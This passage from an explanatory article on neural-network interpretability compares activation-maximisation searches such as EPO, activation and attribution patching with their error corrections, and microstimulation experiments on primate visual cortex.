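Here f(t) is the neuron's activation for passage t. A language model computes the surprise, which is lower for tokens to which it assigns higher probability, and λ sets the weight given to fluency. The best value of λ differs between neurons, so EPO maintains eight passages at once, each with its own value.

Each passage starts as 12 random tokens. In every round, the program makes 32 variants of each passage by replacing one token with one of the 512 that rank highest by gradient at that position. It evaluates all 256 variants and keeps the best for each value of λ, for a total of 76,800 evaluations over 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, the program discards all but one passage, which helps it escape from passages that no single replacement would improve.

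The researchers ran the EPO search 60 times on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, an open language model. The neuron responded strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responded to misspellings such as "exmaple". Odd combinations such as "ie for example" activated it even more strongly than the separate phrases did. The researchers compared EPO's passages with the 64 passages that activated the neuron most strongly in 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of text. At a level of fluency typical of real text, EPO's passages had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those from the Pile. The highest activation EPO found at any level of fluency was 10.2.

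The misspellings and combinations suggest how the neuron works. It seems to add up evidence from several phrases that usually appear separately, so a dataset search would rarely find a passage that contains them together. But once someone has thought of a misspelling such as "exmaple", they can test it with one forward pass and no gradient.

The search has some of the same weaknesses as a dataset search. Below an activation of about 5, the "example" neuron responded to many unrelated things, which its strongest passages don't reveal. For another neuron, in layer 3, EPO found passages with higher activations than any in the dataset, but they didn't suggest a clear description. The results also depended heavily on the random starting point. For the "example" neuron, the best activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs.

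Thompson and colleagues made a broader comparison, using 50 random combinations of activations in each of seven layers. With no restriction on the text, EPO reached higher values than a scan of 100 million tokens. The scan did slightly better when they kept only reasonably fluent passages, so the gradient helped most with unusual text.

Computing time also limits the use of gradient search. A run takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so covering as many neurons as Bills and colleagues did would take almost two years. A dataset search, by contrast, records every neuron in the same pass. Gradient search makes more sense for studying a few neurons and their responses to rare or strange inputs.

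A newer method, *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026), combines both approaches. Its first stage uses no gradients. It extends short passages with tokens that have high probability under the model and keeps the passages that activate the chosen feature most. It then improves them by swapping tokens, with about half the swaps guided by gradients and half by the model's own predictions. In tests on sparse-autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, ADAPT consistently found passages that activated the features more strongly than those found by EPO, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or a purely gradient-free search. Cardoso and colleagues had found that Greedy Coordinate Gradient's success depended strongly on the starting text, so a gradient-free first stage can make the gradients more useful.

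### Models that return only text

None of these methods works on a model that outsiders can reach only through a chat window or similar interface. Users can submit any passage, but the interface returns text, not the activations f(x) that the methods rank, predict or correlate. Without those activations, the lack of gradients makes no difference.

In Feldhus and Kopf's list of studies, the language models whose neurons researchers have described are versions of GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, all of which anyone can download. The closed models GPT-4, Claude and Gemini appear as the models that write the descriptions. Choi and colleagues could not use most closed models as simulators, because the standard method needs the probability of each possible answer, which the models' interfaces don't provide. Developers can study the insides of their own closed models, as Anthropic did when it published descriptions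 of features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

A surrogate can't substitute for a closed language model as it can for the visual cortex, where researchers can fit it to the neuron's own responses. An outsider could train a model to imitate a closed model's text, but two models with quite different neurons can produce similar text. Cardoso and colleagues likewise reject surrogates because each model has its own features.

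Asking the closed model about its neurons does not help either. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that fine-tuned models can describe what activates their own features better than other models can, even when the other models are more capable. But researchers need the real activations to check these descriptions, and a text-only interface does not provide them.

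If a company let outsiders submit text and read the activations, the outsiders could carry out Bills and colleagues' whole procedure and check the results with new sentences, as Huang and colleagues did. They would need access to gradients only for a search such as EPO.

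## A neuron's effect on the output: interventions and their gradient estimates

Knowing which text activates a neuron doesn't show how the neuron affects the model's output. Researchers can measure that effect without gradients by intervening on the neuron. But a language model has so many neurons that intervening on each one can take too much compute, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results instead.

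### Replacing one activation

The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero. In the small network from the worked example, setting h2 to zero raised the output from 4 to 4.5. But if a neuron's activation is always between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 puts the model in a state it never otherwise reaches, and the output may change for that reason alone. Some researchers use the neuron's average activation instead.

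Activation patching takes the replacement value from a second input. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, give an example with two prompts. One names the city Barcelona and leaves the model to fill in the country, and the other does the same with Beijing. To test one neuron, a researcher would:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and record the neuron's activation.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt and record the log-probability of "Spain".
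3. Run the Barcelona prompt again, but overwrite the neuron's activation with its Beijing value, let the later layers continue as usual, and measure how much the log-probability changes.

The prompts differ only in the city, so the experiment picks out neurons that carry information about the city. A neuron that detects a request for a country has about the same activation in both runs, so patching it changes little, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Ablation might reveal such a neuron.

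The result can also depend on the direction of the patch. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, a and b, which are both 1 for Barcelona and 0 for Beijing. Putting the Beijing value of a into the Barcelona run changes nothing, because b is still 1. Putting the Barcelona value of a into the Beijing run raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two activations, only the first patch changes it.

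A small effect doesn't prove that a neuron is unimportant. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* describes a case in GPT-2 Small in which researchers disable certain attention heads, which move information between tokens, and other heads change their behaviour and make up for the loss.

Activation patching has several other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). It is a standard technique, but Zhang and Nanda found little agreement on how to carry it out (2024, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*).

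### Estimating every effect at once

Each neuron needs a separate run at each token. Kramár and colleagues calculate that Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Testing them all would take that many runs for a single pair of prompts.

Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated change = (new activation − old activation) × gradient of the output measure with respect to that activation

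One forward pass on each prompt gives every neuron's old and new activations, and one backward pass from the output measure gives all the gradients. Each estimate then takes one multiplication. In the small network, with the input (1, 0.5), the estimate for setting h2 to zero is (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5, and for h1 it is (0 − 1.5) × 3 = −4.5. Both estimates are exact because the output is a weighted sum of h1 and h2.

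Nanda estimated how much computation attribution patching saves on GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, so it is 30,000 times faster. By the same calculation, it would be nearly 8 million times faster for the model's 307,200 neurons. Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt on Pythia-410M, a small language model with 98,304 feed-forward neurons. Even if each run took only a hundredth of a second, patching those neurons one at a time would take 16 minutes for each position.

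### When the gradient is zero

The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate as the activation moves. Suppose the output is min(a, 1), where a is the activation, so the output rises with a up to 1 and then stays flat. If patching lowers a from 3 to 0, the true change in output is −1, but the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 3) × 0 = 0. If patching instead raises a from 0 to 3, the true change is 1, but the gradient at a = 0 is 1, so the estimate is (3 − 0) × 1 = 3.

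Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along the path between the two values. The gradient is 0 from 3 down to 1, and 1 from 1 down to 0. The average is 1/3, and multiplying it by −3 gives the correct change, −1. In practice, a program samples the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points from 2.85 down to 0.15, three have a gradient of 1, so the estimated change is −0.9.

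For a single neuron, integrated gradients takes more computation than activation patching, which gives the exact answer in one patched run. Zhang and Wang calculate that applying integrated gradients separately to each of the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, with ten points per head, takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. Activation patching would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, as Nanda assumes, integrated gradients takes about 30 times as much computation as patching.

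*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes a version that takes less compute because it moves the whole input gradually from one prompt to the other, so all components share the same few passes. Since all the activations change together, this measures something slightly different from patching one at a time. Suppose the output is a × b and both activations go from 1 to 0. Patching either one alone changes the output by −1. Along the shared path, the gradient for a is b, which falls from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5, so each activation gets a score of −0.5. The scores divide the total change between the two activations but don't show what either does alone.

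Kramár and colleagues found that flat gradients caused many underestimates in attention heads. An attention weight, which sets how much one token draws on another, barely responds to small changes when it is close to 0 or 1. To correct these underestimates, they recalculate the attention weights exactly after the patch and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the min(a, 1) example, this would mean calculating that min(a, 1) falls from 1 to 0, then multiplying that change by the gradient of whatever comes next.

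Kramár and colleagues also found neurons whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the two parts cancel exactly and the neuron appears to do nothing. They reduce this risk by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution blocked each time, then averaging the sizes of the estimates. Of the three most underestimated neurons whose estimates this corrected, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

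### How accurate the estimates are

In Nanda's first comparisons, on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching worked well for the outputs of attention heads and of most layers. It worked badly for the first feed-forward layer and for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. A linear estimate is more likely to fail when a patch changes a lot at once, so it should be more reliable for single neurons than for whole layers.

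For neurons, the estimate's accuracy depends on where the researcher patches. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through an activation function, such as ReLU or a smoother version of it. Overwriting the sum has the same true effect as overwriting the function's output. But in two sizes of Pythia, Zhang and Wang found a median error of about 35% when they estimated the effect from the sum, and 4 to 6% when they estimated it from the output. Researchers should therefore use the output, as Kramár and colleagues did.

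Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from the rest of the network rather than the patched component. Their figures for neurons suggest otherwise, because the two estimates differ only in whether they include the neuron's own activation function. As evidence for their view, they report almost no correlation between the curvature of the activation function and the curvature of the output. But this comparison leaves out how strongly the output depends on each neuron, and that omission could hide a relationship.

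Their correction adds a term for curvature, calculated with an additional backward pass. In Pythia-410M, it reduced the error for sums from 35.2% to 11.7%, but the error for results only from 4.3% to 4.0%. It can't fix the error in the min(a, 1) example, because both the gradient and the curvature are zero at a = 3. In one test on attention heads, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%.

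Estimates with a low median error can also be seriously wrong for important components. In GPT-2 Small, Zhang and Wang found an attention head with the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) changes the backward pass. It treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the factors that rescale each layer's input, so that the calculation is closer to linear. For the outputs of whole feed-forward layers in GPT-2 Large, this raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956, with no additional passes. RelP requires the same access to the weights as a gradient calculation, although the values it sends backward are not true gradients.

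The right method may also depend on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and measured effects in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5, so testing the method only on GR00T would not have revealed that it fails on π0.5.

### Estimating first and checking afterwards

Researchers can limit these errors by using attribution patching to choose which neurons to test, then actually patching those neurons. This reveals any neuron whose effect was overestimated. The main risk is that a neuron with a real effect has an estimate near zero, because researchers then won't test it.

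Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to connections between components. They compared it with ACDC, a program that uses activation patching to find the connections responsible for a task. The estimate identified these connections better and faster than ACDC, which surprised the researchers because the estimate only approximates what ACDC measures. They recommend first using attribution patching to remove unimportant connections, then running ACDC on the rest.

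Methods without gradients can also reduce the number of runs needed. Kramár and colleagues tested one that patches a random subset of components in each run. If the output changes by 0.30 on average when the subset includes a neuron and by 0.25 when it doesn't, the estimated effect of that neuron is 0.05. Each run tests many components at once, much as white-noise experiments on the retina test many stimulus features at once. The method assumes that the effects of different components roughly add up.

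This method and two others that patch groups of components found the important ones with fewer runs than patching one at a time. Attribution patching did better than all three in models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. After it has picked out the most important neurons, researchers can still use random subsets to put a statistical limit on how large an effect it could have missed among the rest.

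A few exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the estimates' errors for a given prompt tend to have the same sign. They patch a small sample of neurons and add the median error to all the other estimates. If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.07, each of the other estimates goes up by 0.03. They use the remaining runs to patch the neurons with the largest estimates.

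They tried this on neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with exact measurements for 256 of the 14,336 neurons in each layer (less than 2%). The average error was 17 to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The gain is modest, and a single correction for all neurons can't fix the estimates for the few whose errors are unusually large.

### Silencing and stimulating living cells

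Experimenters can also intervene on neurons in tissue. In optogenetics, they give chosen cells a gene for a light-sensitive protein, and light excites or silences those cells, depending on the protein. Drugs can quiet a whole region or block a type of signal, as in the retinal experiment that shut off the ON pathway. In microstimulation, an electrode excites the cells around its tip with small pulses of current.

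The effects can be very specific. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient with epilepsy who had electrodes on the surface of the visual cortex. Stimulating a region that responds to faces made the patient see a face on top of whatever object was in view, and stimulating sites that respond to colour made the patient see rainbows. The patient's reports connect activity in each region to what the patient saw, which recordings alone could not do.

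Experimenters can't run backpropagation through tissue, so they have no direct equivalent of attribution patching and have to stimulate one site at a time and measure the result.

That takes many trials, since an animal doesn't always make the same choice. If stimulation raises the probability of a choice from 50% to 60%, the experimenter needs about 200 trials with stimulation and 200 without for the difference to be twice its standard error. Testing all 64 electrodes of an array would take about 25,600 trials for a single set of pictures.

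### Choosing the site with a model

Mehrer and colleagues used a surrogate model to decide which experiments to run on two macaques with electrode arrays in the inferotemporal cortex. In each trial, the monkey saw a picture and then chose which of two others it matched. These two were the ends of a seven-picture sequence that changed gradually from one to the other. The researchers wanted to use stimulation to push the monkey's choice towards a particular end.

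Two to four days before each session, the researchers recorded the monkey's responses to 4,000 generated pictures. They then matched the electrodes to units in an artificial network whose units lie on a flat sheet, with similar units close together, roughly as in the cortex. To find the match, they moved a simulated electrode array over the sheet until the units beneath it responded to the pictures as the recorded sites did.

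The researchers could then stimulate the model instead of the animal. In the simulation, the added activity grew with the pulse rate up to a limit and fell off exponentially with distance from the electrode. For each candidate site, an image generator produced sequences of pictures designed to raise or lower that site's response. The program simulated trials with and without stimulation and predicted how far the choices would shift. The researchers then tested the most promising combinations of site and pictures on the monkeys.

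In the first experiment, predicted and measured shifts had a correlation of 0.53 across both monkeys (p = 0.0012). But the average shift was not significantly above zero, so stimulation didn't reliably push the choices in the intended direction. The second experiment had more candidate sites but only one monkey, because the other's recordings had deteriorated. The average shift was barely significant (p = 0.043), and the correlation with the model's predictions fell to 0.09.

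Neither experiment therefore showed both a reliable shift and accurate predictions for individual sites. The researchers did not compare their results with those from randomly chosen sites and pictures, so the significant shift might have appeared even if the model had not been used to choose them. They say they would need more time with the animals to test this.

Stimulation alone shows effects only for the sites and pictures that the experimenter tries. The model predicted the effects of untried combinations of site and picture, including how activity would spread from the electrode and affect the choice. The researchers made these predictions by running simulated trials, not by following the model's gradients from the choice back to the sites.

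### Why interventions in tissue are coarser

A program can overwrite one neuron at one token and let every other neuron respond normally, whereas an electrode usually affects many cells at once. Mark Histed and colleagues reported in 2009 that microstimulation activates a sparse, scattered set of cells, so the smooth fall-off in Mehrer and colleagues' simulation is at best an average. If behaviour changes, some of these cells matter, but the experimenter can't tell which ones. Stimulation with light can be more selective, because the experimenter can restrict the light-sensitive protein to one cell type, and a focused beam can sometimes reach individual cells.

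It is also hard to set a living cell to a chosen value. Activation patching gives an artificial neuron exactly the activation it has for another input. Microstimulation passes current through an electrode, which drives a group of cells together in a pattern that may never occur in normal vision. In that respect, it is more like setting an artificial neuron to an arbitrary value than like patching.

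Finally, an experimenter can't repeat the same moment in an animal's brain with only one cell changed. A language model gives the same output for the same prompt and settings, apart from tiny rounding differences, so one patched run is enough to measure an effect on that prompt. An animal's attention and motivation vary from trial to trial, and a drug may act long enough for other things to change. Mixing trials with and without stimulation, as Mehrer and colleagues did, makes the comparison fair, but the result is an average over many brain states, and the effect in any one of them may differ from it in size or direction.
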